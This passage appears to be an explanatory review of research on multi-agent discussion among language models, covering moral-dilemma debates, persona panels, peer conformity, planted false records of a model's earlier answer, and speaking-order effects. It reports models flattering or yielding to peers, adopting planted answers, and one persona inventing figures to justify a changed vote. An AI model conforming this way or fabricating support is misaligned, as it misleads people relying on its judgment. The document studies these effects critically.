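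In this case the group ended on a rating of 6 after opening ratings of 2 and 3, whereas in Mara's case it always ended on a verdict that one of its members had held from the start.

### Why shuffling the speakers would not help

The rise in ratings for personal dilemmas is a systematic shift. All the members of a group are copies of one model with the same instructions, so changing their order only swaps their labels. In the notation of the first section, $p_\pi$ is the same for every order $\pi$, so the variance term is zero, but the average $\bar p$ still lies above the solo ratings. Running the discussion in every order and pooling the results would therefore not remove the shift. Removing it would require changing the model, the instructions or the decision to hold a discussion.

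The same discussion might also end differently if it were rerun. If the first copy in the occupied-country case had opened with 4, the ratings might have climbed higher or stopped rising sooner. The researchers repeated each trial three times, but they compared average ratings, not how much the outcomes varied between repeats. Discussion may therefore have made verdicts on individual dilemmas more or less stable while raising the average.

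The upward shift also does not extend to every kind of question. On a set of dilemmas that contrasts harmful acts with harmful omissions, Qwen3 became more accepting of harmful acts in groups ($\beta$ = 1.59), while Qwen2.5 became less so (−1.23). GPT-4.1 and Gemma 3 became less accepting of harmful omissions (−1.92 and −1.05). The direction of the shift therefore depends on both the model and the type of dilemma.

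### Competing explanations

Groups of people also tend to accept more harm for a greater good than individuals do. Psychologists have proposed several causes, including that being in a group reduces stress and negative emotion. In a 2025 experiment that the language-model researchers build on, Rokosz and colleagues tested three other possible causes: that groups give more weight to consequences, give less weight to moral rules, or are less reluctant to act. They found evidence only for the first.

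To compare models with people, the researchers used the same CNI (consequences, norms and inaction) questionnaire, which varies whether an act has the better consequences and whether it breaks a rule. With all six models pooled, groups became significantly more accepting only of acts that raise welfare and also respect the rule (p = 0.045). The researchers interpret this as greater sensitivity to consequences, as in people. But more respect for rules would have the same effect, since these acts also follow the rule. Greater sensitivity to consequences should also have raised the ratings of beneficial acts that break a rule, but those ratings didn't rise significantly in the pooled results.

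GPT-4.1 groups became more accepting only of rule-breaking acts with the best consequences, though the evidence for this is weak (p = 0.049). Llama 3.3 groups became more accepting of many acts, including some with the worst overall outcome, so better cost-benefit reasoning cannot explain their shift.

The Oxford Utilitarianism Scale divides utilitarian attitudes into willingness to harm some people for the benefit of others and equal concern for everyone, including strangers. Willingness to harm rose significantly in groups of every model except Qwen3. The researchers write that equal concern also rose overall, but their table shows a negative change for five of the six models, significant for three. Perhaps the signs in the table are reversed. If they are correct, the groups became more willing to sacrifice people and less concerned for strangers, a combination that a consistent utilitarian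 would reject.

The tone of the arguments changed too. An emotion classifier labelled 39% of solo arguments and 19% of group arguments as disgust. A second classifier found approval in 12% of solo arguments and 33% of group arguments. This resembles the stress explanation for people, but the approval may be for the other speaker rather than the harmful act. In the occupied-country discussion, almost every turn begins with appreciation for what the other copy just wrote. The researchers conclude that the features of argument that predict utilitarian judgments in people don't explain the models' shift; the cause of the rise in ratings is much less well established than the rise itself.

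### Two ethics panels on ventilators

Copies of a single model can be made less alike by giving each a different part to play. In *Simulating Ethics*, Hazem Zohny used OpenAI's o3 to play all six members of a panel advising hospitals in England that have 32 ventilators for 58 patients. Each persona gave an opening statement and a rebuttal, then voted secretly for one of four policies, all of which rank patients by their chance of survival:

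- Option 1 reassesses patients every 48 hours and can move a ventilator from someone who is getting worse to someone else.
- Option 2 holds a lottery if patients tie for the last ventilator, with an extra ticket for people from the most deprived areas and for front-line health workers.
- Option 3 allocates each ventilator once and forbids taking it away for another patient's sake.
- Option 4 works like Option 1 but gives essential workers extra points.

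Zohny held two debates. For the second, he replaced the Catholic bioethicist and the care ethicist with a deontologist, who judges acts by universal duties, and a legal arbiter.

| Persona | Vote in debate 1 | Vote in debate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Disability-rights advocate | Option 2 | Option 2 |
| Intensive-care nurse | Option 1 | Option 2 |
| Consequentialist | Option 1 | Option 2 |
| Virtue ethicist | Option 2 | Option 3 |
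| Catholic bioethicist | Option 2 | not on the panel |
| Care ethicist | Option 2 | not on the panel |
| Deontologist | not on the panel | Option 3 |
| Legal arbiter | not on the panel | Option 2 |

Both panels chose Option 2 by four votes to two, but only the disability-rights advocate voted for it both times. Zohny writes in the summary that all four personas who served on both panels changed their final positions, although the advocate's vote stayed the same.

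The coalitions and their arguments changed between the two debates. In the first, the majority argued that taking ventilators away from patients amounted to intentional killing, discriminated against disabled people who recover slowly, or damaged trust between patients and carers. In the second, the legal arbiter argued that no English legal authority supports withdrawing treatment solely to give it to someone else. The nurse and the consequentialist now voted with the arbiter, while the virtue ethicist joined the deontologist in demanding an explicit ban.

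The consequentialist's switch from Option 1 to Option 2 shows that its calculations did little to constrain its choice, and Zohny calls its reasoning "adaptively convenient". In the first debate, it claimed that Option 1 would save six to nine more people than policies without reallocation. In the second, it estimated that choosing Option 2 would lose under 2% of survivors, or about one person at most, and used newly invented figures for public trust, litigation and staff trauma to argue that other benefits outweighed this loss.

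Option 2 doesn't mention withdrawal, but the personas read it as ruling out withdrawal for reallocation, and much of the majority's case in both debates depends on that reading. Since o3 played every persona, it was unlikely that any of them would read the option differently. Zohny himself suggests that o3 may lean towards policies that seem fair and uncontroversial. If so, the matching outcomes reflect the model more than any convergence of ethical theories.

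Two debates can show that such a change of votes is possible, but not what caused it. Suppose each of the four personas in both debates favours one of two options and votes for it 80% of the time, whoever else is on the panel. Each persona's votes would then differ between the two debates 32% of the time, and at least three of the four would switch in about 10% of such pairs of debates. The personas also read one another's speeches, so their votes may well move together, which would make this coincidence more likely.

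Speaking order is another possible cause. Zohny lists the disability-rights advocate first in the first debate and the deontologist first in the second. If the personas spoke in that order, the second debate had a different opening speaker as well as different members. As with the Reddit debates, separating the effects of order, membership and chance would require repeated runs in shuffled orders.

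The final policy may not have depended on anyone changing their mind. If the four continuing personas had kept their earlier votes, Option 2 would still have led in the second debate, with three votes to Option 1's two and Option 3's one.

### Personas that yield and personas that hold out

In *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) tested personas on a much larger scale. They selected 131 Reddit dilemmas on which equal numbers of human readers had blamed the narrator and the other party. They combined ages, genders, countries, social classes, political ideologies and personality traits into 500 personas, which they assigned to four models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B.

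Each persona first rated every dilemma alone, from 1 (the narrator is strongly to blame) to 5 (the others are strongly to blame). For each dilemma, Liu and colleagues then drew ten pairs of personas that disagreed. Each pair took turns debating for up to five rounds and stopped early if their ratings converged. The researchers instructed the personas to put intellectual honesty above consistency, which left them free to change their minds.

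Ideology and personality influenced the initial stances most. Libertarian-left personas blamed the narrator least, and authoritarian-right personas blamed the narrator most. The underlying model also mattered. Without any persona, average ratings ranged from 2.61 for Llama to 3.15 for Qwen3. Roles could have a larger effect than the choice of model. GPT-4o averaged 2.72 when it judged as an outside observer, 3.30 when it imagined itself as the narrator and 1.82 as the narrator's opponent.

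Liu and colleagues measured how often debating pairs reached consensus and, when they did, how often each persona's final rating matched its initial one. Open, agreeable and conscientious personas reached consensus more often, but personas low in openness, agreeableness or extraversion more often kept their initial rating when a debate ended in consensus, so they had more influence on the outcome. Libertarian-right personas did well on both measures and usually needed fewer turns. Authoritarian personas of the left and right debated for longer and agreed less often.

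These differences partly follow from the instructions. The low-openness description tells the model that it dislikes being challenged, and the high-agreeableness description tells it to put others first and be a team player, so it's no surprise that the first model holds out and the second yields. The experiment still shows that a few lines about temperament that have no bearing on the dilemma can affect whose judgment prevails.

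Debate also raised the probability that a model assigned to the rating it chose, from roughly 76% before the debate to 99% at the end, whether or not the model had changed its rating. Rerunning only the last turn would therefore nearly always give the same rating, even if rerunning the whole debate gave a different one.

Reversing the speaking order had no significant effect on how often pairs reached consensus (p = 0.61 for GPT-4o and 0.70 for Llama). This fits the Reddit results, because both personas had given a rating before reading anything from the other, as in a synchronous debate. But the test could miss an effect on whose view prevails. If the first speaker always won, reversing the order would reverse the verdict and leave the consensus rate unchanged.

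### Choosing the members

Averaging over speaking orders only removes the influence of order within a group. A group with different members has its own average, so whoever chooses the members partly determines the verdict, even if the order is fixed or balanced. Much of this influence would remain in a simple vote, because a panel of authoritarian-right personas will blame narrators more than a libertarian-left panel before anyone has spoken.

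Discussion changes how much each member's initial stance counts. If one persona blames Mara and another blames nobody, their separate verdicts tie. If the first is disagreeable and the second is agreeable, a discussion will probably end with Mara at fault, but swapping their temperaments would probably clear her.

A group's verdict can depend on who its members are for good reason. A lawyer on a ventilator panel may point out that a policy is illegal, and the others can check the claim and change their votes because of it. But if a verdict against Mara depends on which persona was more stubborn, it gives her flatmate no better reason to ask for the money.

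## One model facing its peers on a moral dilemma

When every member of a group can change its verdict, it is hard to tell why any one of them did. Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, therefore tested one model at a time and controlled what it read. They varied how far an opposing view was from the model's own, who supposedly held that view, and how many peers agreed with the model.

The 78 dilemmas range from trolley problems and hospital bed rationing to everyday conflicts. Each offers two options, and the model answers on a scale from 1 (strongly prefer option A) to 7 (strongly prefer option B). The eight models were GPT-4o, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 4.5 from Anthropic, DeepSeek-V3.2, Microsoft's Phi-4, and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 and Qwen-3.7-Max. Phi-4 and Qwen-2.5 are small models, with 14 billion and 7 billion parameters.

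### Reading a stance from probabilities

Before a model prints a digit, it assigns a probability to every digit it could print. For seven of the eight models, Wang and Koch could obtain the logarithms of these probabilities, $\ell_i$ for digit $i$, and they rescaled them so that the seven possible answers add up to one:

$$P(i)=\frac{e^{\ell_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{7}e^{\ell_j}}.$$

In this invented example, a model rates how much Mara is at fault, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (entirely). It rates her first on its own, then again after reading an argument for a rating of 3.

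| | Probability of 3 | of 4 | of 5 | of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| After the argument for 3 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.10 |

The most likely answer is 5 both times, so comparing one printed answer from each stage would probably show no change. But the probability of the original answer has fallen by 0.15, and the probability of the position argued for has risen by 0.20. The average position has dropped from 4.85 to 4.30, which closes 0.55 of the two-point gap, or 28%.

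The same probabilities show how much the answer would vary between reruns. This model would give an answer other than 5 in 40% of its solo runs. Wang and Koch treat the probabilities as a measure of belief, which overstates what they show. The prompts required the digit before any justification, so the probabilities leave out whatever a model might conclude by writing out its reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5's probabilities were not available, so Wang and Koch asked it each question 20 times and counted the answers. This method can easily miss an answer with a probability of 1% or 2%.

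### Nearby views and distant ones

In the first study, the prompt gave the model its own most likely answer and one or two sentences in favour of another position. One dilemma asks whether a single young adult or a middle-aged parent of three should get a hospital bed first. If the model's answer was 5, which leans towards the parent, the prompt might include an argument for position 1, four points away, on the grounds that the young adult has more years of life to gain.

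The table shows how much of the gap each model's average position closed. The threshold, given with its 95% confidence interval, is the distance at which the effect of further distance changes.

| Model | Gap closed, up to 2 points away | Gap closed, 4 or more points away | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 31% | 7% | 3.6 [2.2, 4.4] |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4% | 28% | 3.5 [3.0, 4.0] |
| Phi-4 | 43% | 20% | 2.3 [2.0, 4.7] |
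| Qwen-2.5 | 40% | 38% | no reliable estimate |
| GPT-5.4 | 47% | 13% | 4.5 [3.2, 4.9] |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 43% | 24% | no reliable estimate |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | 50% | 21% | no reliable estimate |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46% | 12% | 4.1 [3.4, 4.4] |

Six of the eight models moved a much smaller fraction of the way towards distant views than towards nearby ones. At these average rates, a moderate opponent would influence GPT-5.4 more than an extreme one. An argument for 3 would move it from 5 by about 0.9 points, and an argument for 1 by only about 0.5. Distant arguments still made the models less likely to give their original answers. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 read an argument four points away, the probability of its original answer fell by 0.345. Only 0.002 of that went to the position argued for, and the rest went to other answers.

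Wang and Koch conclude that newer models accept views from a wider range. The thresholds are weak evidence for this, because the confidence intervals for GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 overlap and three models have no usable estimate. The basic finding that models adopt distant views less often is better supported, and it held after an adjustment for how persuasive another model judged each argument to be. However, a model that starts at an end of the scale is at least three points from the midpoint, so it cannot receive a nearby opposing view. GPT-5.4 started at an end on 49 of the 62 dilemmas in this test, so its result for nearby views comes from the other 13. A regression that accounts for how extreme the starting position was still finds that adoption falls with distance in five of the eight models.

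Wang and Koch also tested four of the models on 17 questions with a correct answer and found no consistent distance effect. They suggest that models distinguish facts they should revise from values they may keep. The figures hardly support this, since distance can have little effect when a model is sure of a fact. The models barely moved on the factual questions at any distance, and Qwen-3.7-Max did not move at all.

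If models move mainly towards nearby views, a series of small steps could move a model further than a single distant argument would. In the discussion about the parent in the occupied country, the ratings climbed one point at a time from 2 to 6. This study used only one argument per trial, so it does not show whether a first speaker at 6 would have had the same effect.

### A false record of the model's own answer

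In the second study, Wang and Koch picked a position that the model had given some probability but not ranked first, and planted it in the prompt with a line such as "Note that your previous answer to this question was: 3." Other versions attributed the 3 to the user or another AI assistant, or asked the model to consider position 3 and evaluate it carefully. A model counted as adopting the planted position if it gave that position a higher probability than its original choice. A second prompt then repeated the planted line and added an argument for the original choice.

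| Model | Adopted as its own earlier answer | As the user's | As another AI's | When asked to consider it | Adopted positions that survived the counterargument |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91% | 44% | 17% | 76% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80% | 61% | 49% | 55% | 31% |
| Qwen-2.5 | 100% | 100% | 61% | 90% | 86% |
| Phi-4 | 18% | 18% | 10% | 97% | 42% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13% | 11% | 8% | 85% | 27% |
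| GPT-5.4-mini | 20% | 14% | 10% | 53% | 29% |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | 41% | 13% | 14% | 73% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19% | 12% | 7% | 54% | 47% |

People's conformity also depends on who the pressure comes from. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) cites a 1990 experiment in which public conformity was 58% under pressure from people's own group and 8% under pressure from another group. For GPT-4o, the difference between "your" answer and another AI's was even larger.

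The effect is much weaker in the newer models, which Wang and Koch link to efforts to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to go along with a user's views. However, their grouping by age is inconsistent. They put Phi-4 with the older models in the first study and with the newer ones here, although DeepSeek-V3.2 is more recent than Phi-4. A line in the prompt can also still sway the newer models. GPT-5.4 adopted a planted position 13% of the time when the prompt presented it as the model's own, and 85% of the time when the prompt only asked it to consider that position. The request may have acted as a hint about the desired answer, and anyone who writes the instructions for a debate could give such a hint by accident.

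On 20 of the dilemmas, Wang and Koch varied the wording of the line to find out which part mattered. In the pooled results for four models, the word "your" had an effect and "Note that" did not, but the individual models differed. GPT-4o adopted the position 81% of the time when the line had both parts, but at most 24% of the time when it had only one. For Qwen-3.7-Max, "your" was enough, and the two GPT-5.4 models responded much the same to every version.

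This is anchoring on a stated history. The model receives both true and false records of its earlier answer as text in the prompt. The experiment also addresses an ambiguity in the inertia estimates from the Reddit debates, where a model might repeat its verdict because the prompt showed it that verdict or because it judged the case the same way again. The second explanation can't account for a model keeping a planted position, because the model preferred a different one.

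In a debate, the record of a model's earlier answer is true, but that answer may be one the model rarely gives. Suppose a copy of GPT-4o would answer 5 in 80% of runs and 3 in 20%. If it answers 3 in the first round, the next prompt presents 3 as the model's own answer. If a true record works like a false one, 3 then becomes more probable than 5 about nine times in ten. For GPT-5.4 this would happen about one time in eight. An independent baseline avoids this problem because none of its answers appear in a later prompt.

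Wang and Koch write that a counterargument dislodges an adopted position in only a minority of cases, but their figures show this only for Qwen-2.5. In each of the other seven models, the counterargument dislodged most adopted positions, and 26% to 47% survived. Because the second prompt still contained the false record, the positions that survived aren't evidence of any deeper commitment. Repeating the test without that record would show whether anything else keeps the position in place.

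### Support from one peer

The third study resembles a debate more closely. A focal model states its position, three peers respond in turn, and the focal model reads the discussion and answers again. The peers are copies of the same model that are instructed to take fixed positions. Between zero and three of them support the focal model's position, and the rest oppose it. Wang and Koch left out Claude Sonnet 4.5 because of the cost of repeated sampling.

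They counted a model as conforming if, after the discussion, the probability of its initial answer was below one half.

| Model | Three supporters | Two supporters, one opponent | One supporter, two opponents | Three opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 19.1% | 10.1% | 2.9% | 43.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 13.4% | 8.7% | 8.6% | 37.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.9% | 10.2% | 18.6% | 60.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.0% | 2.2% | 1.6% | 13.7% |
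| Qwen-3.7-Max | 17.0% | 11.4% | 8.8% | 52.2% |
| Phi-4 | 18.2% | 19.7% | 55.8% | 90.2% |
| Qwen-2.5 | 35.2% | 65.5% | 85.1% | 93.0% |

The five models that Wang and Koch class as more capable conformed in 41.5% of trials against unanimous opposition, compared with 91.5% for Phi-4 and Qwen-2.5. Most of the five hardly reacted to a two-to-one majority. Wang and Koch describe the two weaker models as yielding nearly linearly, losing about the same amount of confidence with each opponent. Their description fits the general trend, but the first opponent had little effect on Phi-4 and a larger effect on Qwen-2.5 than any later opponent did.

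GPT-4o, GPT-5.4-mini and Qwen-3.7-Max were most confident in their initial answer when one peer supported them and two opposed them. The probability of GPT-4o's answer rose by 0.27 in that case, but by only 0.13 when all three peers agreed with it. One explanation is that the supporter supplies arguments that may answer the opponents' objections. Against three opponents, the focal model reads nothing in its favour except its own opening statement. In the one example that Wang and Koch print, the supporter speaks first.

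This doesn't explain why one supporter should help more than three. Part of the answer may be how Wang and Koch count conformity. Supporters shared the focal model's side but not always its exact position, so a model at 5 could move to 7 after reading three supporters. The model would then be more convinced of its side, but the probability of its initial answer would have fallen, so the trial may count as conformity. That would also explain why 14.5% of the more capable models' trials showed "conformity" when nobody had opposed them. Models may also change some answers without any peers. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) addresses this possibility by measuring a baseline without speakers.

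The final prompt also contains the focal model's own first answer, labelled as its own. The second study suggests that this label alone can raise the probability of that answer. The label was present at every level of support, so it cannot explain the differences between levels, but it may make the models look more resistant than they would without it.

### Asch's partners and dissenters

The design goes back to the psychologist Solomon Asch. *Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) describes experiments in which seven to nine students said aloud which of three lines matched a standard line. All but one were following instructions, and on 12 of 18 trials they all gave the same wrong answer before the remaining student's turn. People judging alone made mistakes less than 1% of the time, but the 123 students who faced the false majority gave its answer in 36.8% of their judgments. About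 a quarter of these students never yielded. *The Psychologist* stresses that 63.2% of responses defied the majority and that only 5% of participants always went along with it.

A partner who gave the correct answer cut the errors to about a quarter of their previous rate. *LLMs Trust Their Own* reports a larger drop for Asch's 1951 work, from about 32% to 5.5%. To test whether the partner helped by being right or just by disagreeing, Asch then had one person give an answer even more wrong than the majority's. Errors fell to 9%, even though nobody supported the student's view.

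That last result may not apply to moral questions. Vernon Allen and John Levine, whose 1968 work on social support Wang and Koch cite, found in 1971 that conformity dropped even when the dissenter wore thick glasses and complained of not seeing the lines well, according to Macmillan's textbook chapter *Conformity*. *Extreme dissent, conformity reduction and the bases of social influence* (Levine, Saxe and Ranelli, 1975) compared visual questions with questions of opinion. A dissenter who gave the popular answer reduced conformity on both, but a dissenter more extreme than the majority significantly reduced it only on the visual questions. On questions of opinion, then, people seem to need someone who agrees with them. Wang and Koch's lone dissenter always took the focal model's side, so their study cannot show whether models need agreement or only a break in the majority.

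Asch's figures also suggest that the models' results may overstate the ally effect. Wang and Koch always used three peers, so replacing an opponent with an ally also reduced the number of opponents from three to two. In Asch's experiments, that reduction alone cut errors from 31.8% to 13.6%. If models respond similarly to the number of opponents, a good part of the fall from 41.5% to 7.3% in the more capable group is not due to the ally's support. A condition with two opponents and no third peer would separate the two causes.

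### Capability and independence

Wang and Koch interpret the third study as a sign that more capable models are more socially independent. They acknowledge that the more capable models in their sample also tend to be newer, and that the less capable group has only two models. Those two are also the smallest. Each discussion was between copies of a single model, so Phi-4 faced only arguments written by Phi-4, and likewise for GPT-5.4. The comparison therefore can't separate how well a model resists persuasion from how well it persuades.

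The pattern does not hold within the more capable group. Against three opponents, GPT-5.4 conformed in 60.2% of trials, more than the older GPT-4o (43.2%) and far more than its smaller version (13.7%). The probability of GPT-5.4's initial answer fell by 0.38, about as much as for Phi-4 (0.36) and Qwen-2.5 (0.39). Unlike those two models, GPT-5.4 yields little when it has any support.

Gradual yielding isn't a sign of weakness in people either. Latane and Wolf (1981), in *The Social Impact of Majorities and Minorities*, propose that influence grows as $I=sN^t$, where $N$ is the number of people on the other side, $s$ is the influence of one person, and $t$ is less than one, so each further person adds less. In a campus survey about local newspapers, students signed under "yes" or "no" on sheets that already carried signatures. When there was a single earlier signature, 20% of those who would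 otherwise have disagreed conformed, and conformity grew roughly with the cube root of the number of signatures. Latane and Wolf contrast this pattern with Asch's students, who hardly responded to a single opponent but often yielded to three, and suggest that those students trusted their eyes enough to need considerable pressure before yielding. A moral dilemma has more in common with the survey than with Asch's line-judging task, and Qwen-2.5, one of the two models that Wang and Koch class as less capable, comes closest to the diminishing effect that people showed in the survey.

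The word "conformity" also covers different kinds of change. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) has models fill in a blank in a sentence and separates words that a model sometimes gives on its own from words that it never does. If peers make a model choose a word of the first kind more often, they may only have settled its uncertainty. Choosing a word of the second kind is closer to what Asch's students did when they named a line they could see was wrong. Dividing Wang and Koch's trials in a similar way would show how often the models gave up a firm view and how often they had been undecided.

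A model that holds out is not necessarily right. The dilemmas have no agreed answers, and the number of models that support an answer is not a reason for or against it. Six of the seven models also defended their initial position more strongly the closer it was to an end of the scale, which favours members with extreme views, whatever their reasons. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply (2026)* applies the same social pressure to factual and moral questions and finds that models distinguish helpful from harmful pressure on facts but not on morals. A model that resists all moral pressure would be more stable than one that always gives way, but no better at telling good objections from bad ones.

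Finally, the focal model always answered before its peers. In the Reddit debates, GPT-4.1 resisted the other models' influence only after it had given its own verdict. The third study does not rule out that GPT-5.4-mini would likewise follow the others if it spoke last in a round-robin debate.

### A lone dissenter in a group

The third study suggests that whether a group ends in agreement can depend mostly on whether any peer happens to side with a model the others oppose. Suppose a model blames Mara, and each of its three peers independently clears her with a probability of 80%. All three would then oppose it in 51% of runs. With GPT-4o's rates from the table, the model would abandon its answer in about 24% of all runs, and in nine in ten of those, no peer would have taken its side.

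When the ally speaks could also matter. If it speaks early in a round-robin debate, everyone after it sees a divided group, but if it speaks last, the others have already responded to a group that looked unanimous. This would matter most for models that yield only to unanimity, while a model like Qwen-2.5, which responds to each opponent, would shift more gradually.

Members of a real discussion can change sides, unlike the peers in Wang and Koch's study. Asch tested this by giving each student a partner who supported them for six trials and then joined the majority. While they had the partner's support, 18 of 27 students were completely independent. After the partner switched, the students gave the wrong answer about as often as those who had never had a partner. Errors rose less when the partner instead left the room for an appointment. If models respond similarly, two dissenters could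 hold out together for several rounds until one happens to give the majority's answer, leaving the other facing a unanimous group.

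## Changing the speaking order in political debates and on exam questions

Besides the Reddit debates, two experiments varied the speaking order while keeping the models and questions the same. In political debates, the order affected the first few rounds but made little visible difference by the end. On exam questions, where the right answers were known, it changed the final answer.

### A Republican, a Democrat and a neutral agent

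In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate*, Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues (2025) had three copies of Meta's Llama 3.2 play a Republican, a Democrat and a neutral American. Their topics included a ban on "partial birth" abortions, stricter gun laws and a new factory that would create jobs but pollute. Each agent gave an opening statement, debated for ten rounds and gave a closing statement. The two partisans tried to win over the neutral agent, who had instructions to listen to both. Another model, Mistral 7B, scored how far each statement agreed with a set proposition, from 1 (strongly disagrees) to 7 (strongly agrees).

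Bandaru and colleagues tried all six speaking orders. Order significantly affected average scores for abortion (p = 0.00017), climate change (p = 0.000035) and gun violence (p = 0.010). In the opening statements and early rounds, all three agents tended to lean further right when the Republican spoke first and further left when the Democrat did. By the closing statements, attitudes were about the same whether a partisan or the neutral agent had spoken first.

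A p-value doesn't measure how big a difference is, and Bandaru and colleagues don't give the average scores for each order, so the early shift could be half a point or two points. They also don't report a test of the claim that the shift had disappeared by the end. If their comparison pooled the two partisans, a lasting shift to the right after a Republican opening could have cancelled out a lasting shift to the left after a Democratic one.

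In the other experiments, the neutral agent spoke first so that neither partisan could influence how the debate began. But the neutral agent's scores were closer to the Democrat's than to the Republican's, so this order may start the debate with the model's own leaning.

### One strong model and two weak ones

In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) used seven Google, OpenAI, Meta and Mistral models to build ten teams, each with one stronger model and two copies of a weaker one. Each team answered 798 multiple-choice questions. The agents spoke in turn for four rounds, each reading everything that came before, and a majority vote among the last-round answers decided the team's answer. The strong agent spoke either first or last in every round.

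To measure who prevailed, Xu and colleagues also asked each model every question alone. Call the strong model's solo answer $a_S$, the weak model's $a_W$ and the team's final answer $a_F$. Counting only the questions where $a_S \neq a_W$, the strong agent's influence is

$$I_S=\frac{\#\{a_F=a_S\}}{\#\{a_F=a_S\}+\#\{a_F=a_W\}}.$$

The measure leaves out questions on which the two models agreed from the start, and debates that ended on an answer neither had given alone. About 45% of questions remain. In Mara's case, only model A blamed her when asked alone. Its influence is 100% if it speaks first and 0% if it speaks last.

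| Benchmark | Influence, strong agent first | Influence, strong agent last | Accuracy, strong agent first | Accuracy, strong agent last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 82.2% | 63.1% | 75.0% | 73.9% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 74.7% | 53.6% | 60.7% | 58.6% |
| SuperGPQA (285 graduate disciplines) | 81.1% | 45.2% | 54.0% | 49.3% |
| AQuA-RAT (algebra word problems) | 81.4% | 73.3% | 85.5% | 84.0% |
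| Average | 79.8% | 58.8% | 68.8% | 66.4% |

In all 40 comparisons, covering every team on every benchmark, the strong agent had more influence when it spoke first. The gap was widest on SuperGPQA when Gemini 2.5 Flash worked with two copies of the smaller Flash-Lite. Flash's answer prevailed in 80% of disagreements when it spoke first and in 22% when it spoke last.

Accuracy was higher with the strong agent first in only 30 of the 40 comparisons, and the average gain was 2.3 points. A shift of 21 points on 45% of the questions means the order changed which side won on at least about 9% of all questions. Many of those changes did not affect overall accuracy, because one wrong answer replaced another or because gains on some questions offset losses on others. Working alone, the strong models were 21 points more accurate than the weak ones (62.3% against 41.3%). If the questions where the order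 changed the winner had been a random sample of the disagreements, this difference in accuracy would have produced a gain of about four points. The order therefore seems to have mattered most on questions where the strong model had a smaller advantage.

The first-speaker effect was also larger when the two models were closer in ability. Xu and colleagues' regression implies that speaking first raised a strong model's influence by about 26 points when it had an 8-point lead in solo accuracy, and by about 15 points when it had a 36-point lead.

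When the strong agent spoke last, it had the disadvantages of speaking late and of facing two earlier answers, which were usually the same because they came from copies of one model. Wang and Koch found that most models yield far more to unanimous opposition than to a divided group, so being outnumbered may account for part of the 21 points. Xu and colleagues tested only these two orders. Putting the strong agent in the middle, where it would face only one earlier answer, would help to separate the two causes.

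The strong agent won most disagreements even when it spoke last, although the two copies of the weak model would have outvoted it almost every time in a simple count of solo answers. So the arguments, or at least something in the exchange, helped the strong agent's answer win, and how often it won depended on the speaking order.

### Making the last speaker less agreeable

One SuperGPQA question is about how engineers choose the dimensions of a key, the small part that locks a wheel to a shaft. When answering alone, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly chose the diameter of the shaft, while Flash-Lite chose the thickness of the key. When Gemini 2.5 Flash spoke after two copies of Flash-Lite, it gave their answer and never mentioned its own. All three kept the wrong answer to the end.

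Xu and colleagues then prompted the last speaker to have low agreeableness, telling it to challenge flaws in others' reasoning and to resist changing its answer without strong counter-evidence. This time the last speaker kept the correct answer, and both copies of Flash-Lite adopted it in the second round. The table shows the average effect of this and related prompts across all teams, always with the strong agent last.

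| Who received a personality prompt | Change in strong agent's influence, in points | Change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Strong agent, less agreeable | +9.6 | +1.6 |
| Strong agent, more agreeable | −11.1 | −5.1 |
| Weak agents, less agreeable | −4.8 | −2.4 |
| Weak agents, more agreeable | +3.8 | 0.0 |
| Strong agent less agreeable, weak agents more agreeable | +12.6 | +0.8 |

The first remedy restored less than half of the influence that the strong agent lost by speaking last, but about 70% of the lost accuracy. Also making the weak agents more agreeable gave the strong agent more influence but lowered accuracy. Xu and colleagues explain the drop by arguing that the weak agents are sometimes right when the strong one is wrong, and that agreeable weak agents give up useful answers too easily. This is consistent with the teams beating the strong model working alone, even when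 the strong agent spoke last. But the two remedies differ by less than one point of accuracy, and Xu and colleagues don't report a significance test for that difference or count how often a weak agent abandoned a correct answer.

Part of these effects may come from having any personality prompt at all. Xu and colleagues also tried prompts for high and low extraversion, and both reduced the influence of the side that received them by three or four points. The strong agent's 3.8-point gain when its opponents were made more agreeable is about the same size, so it may have nothing to do with agreeableness. The 9.6-point gain can't be explained this way because it went to the side with the prompt.

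The effect of a personality prompt also depends on its wording. In a check with one team, a shorter prompt named the trait but left out the instructions about when to change an answer. The strong agent's influence then differed by only 4 points between low and high agreeableness, compared with about 21 points for the full prompts across all teams. The remedy therefore seems to consist mostly of telling a model explicitly not to give in. It is also unclear whether this makes the speaking order matter less. Xu and colleagues gave personality prompts only to teams in which the strong agent spoke last, and a stubborn strong agent might gain just as much influence when it speaks first.

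### Last on the page, first to speak

Xu and colleagues cite a result that seems to contradict theirs. In *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) found that viewpoints placed later in a prompt carry more weight. Their agents all answered at the same time, then each read a list of solutions and answered again. With ten agents and one round of revision, moving the correct solutions to the end of the list raised accuracy on logic puzzles from 41.2% to 64.0% for Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, and from 87.2% to 90.4% for GPT-4o-mini.

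In a more extreme test, Zhang and colleagues showed a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 up to 40 correct and 40 incorrect solutions to the same puzzle. With all 80 in the prompt and the incorrect ones last, its accuracy on three puzzles was 0%, 4% and 2%. With the correct ones last, it was 94%, 100% and 78%. Ten incorrect solutions after 40 correct ones lowered accuracy to 50%, 52% and 20%.

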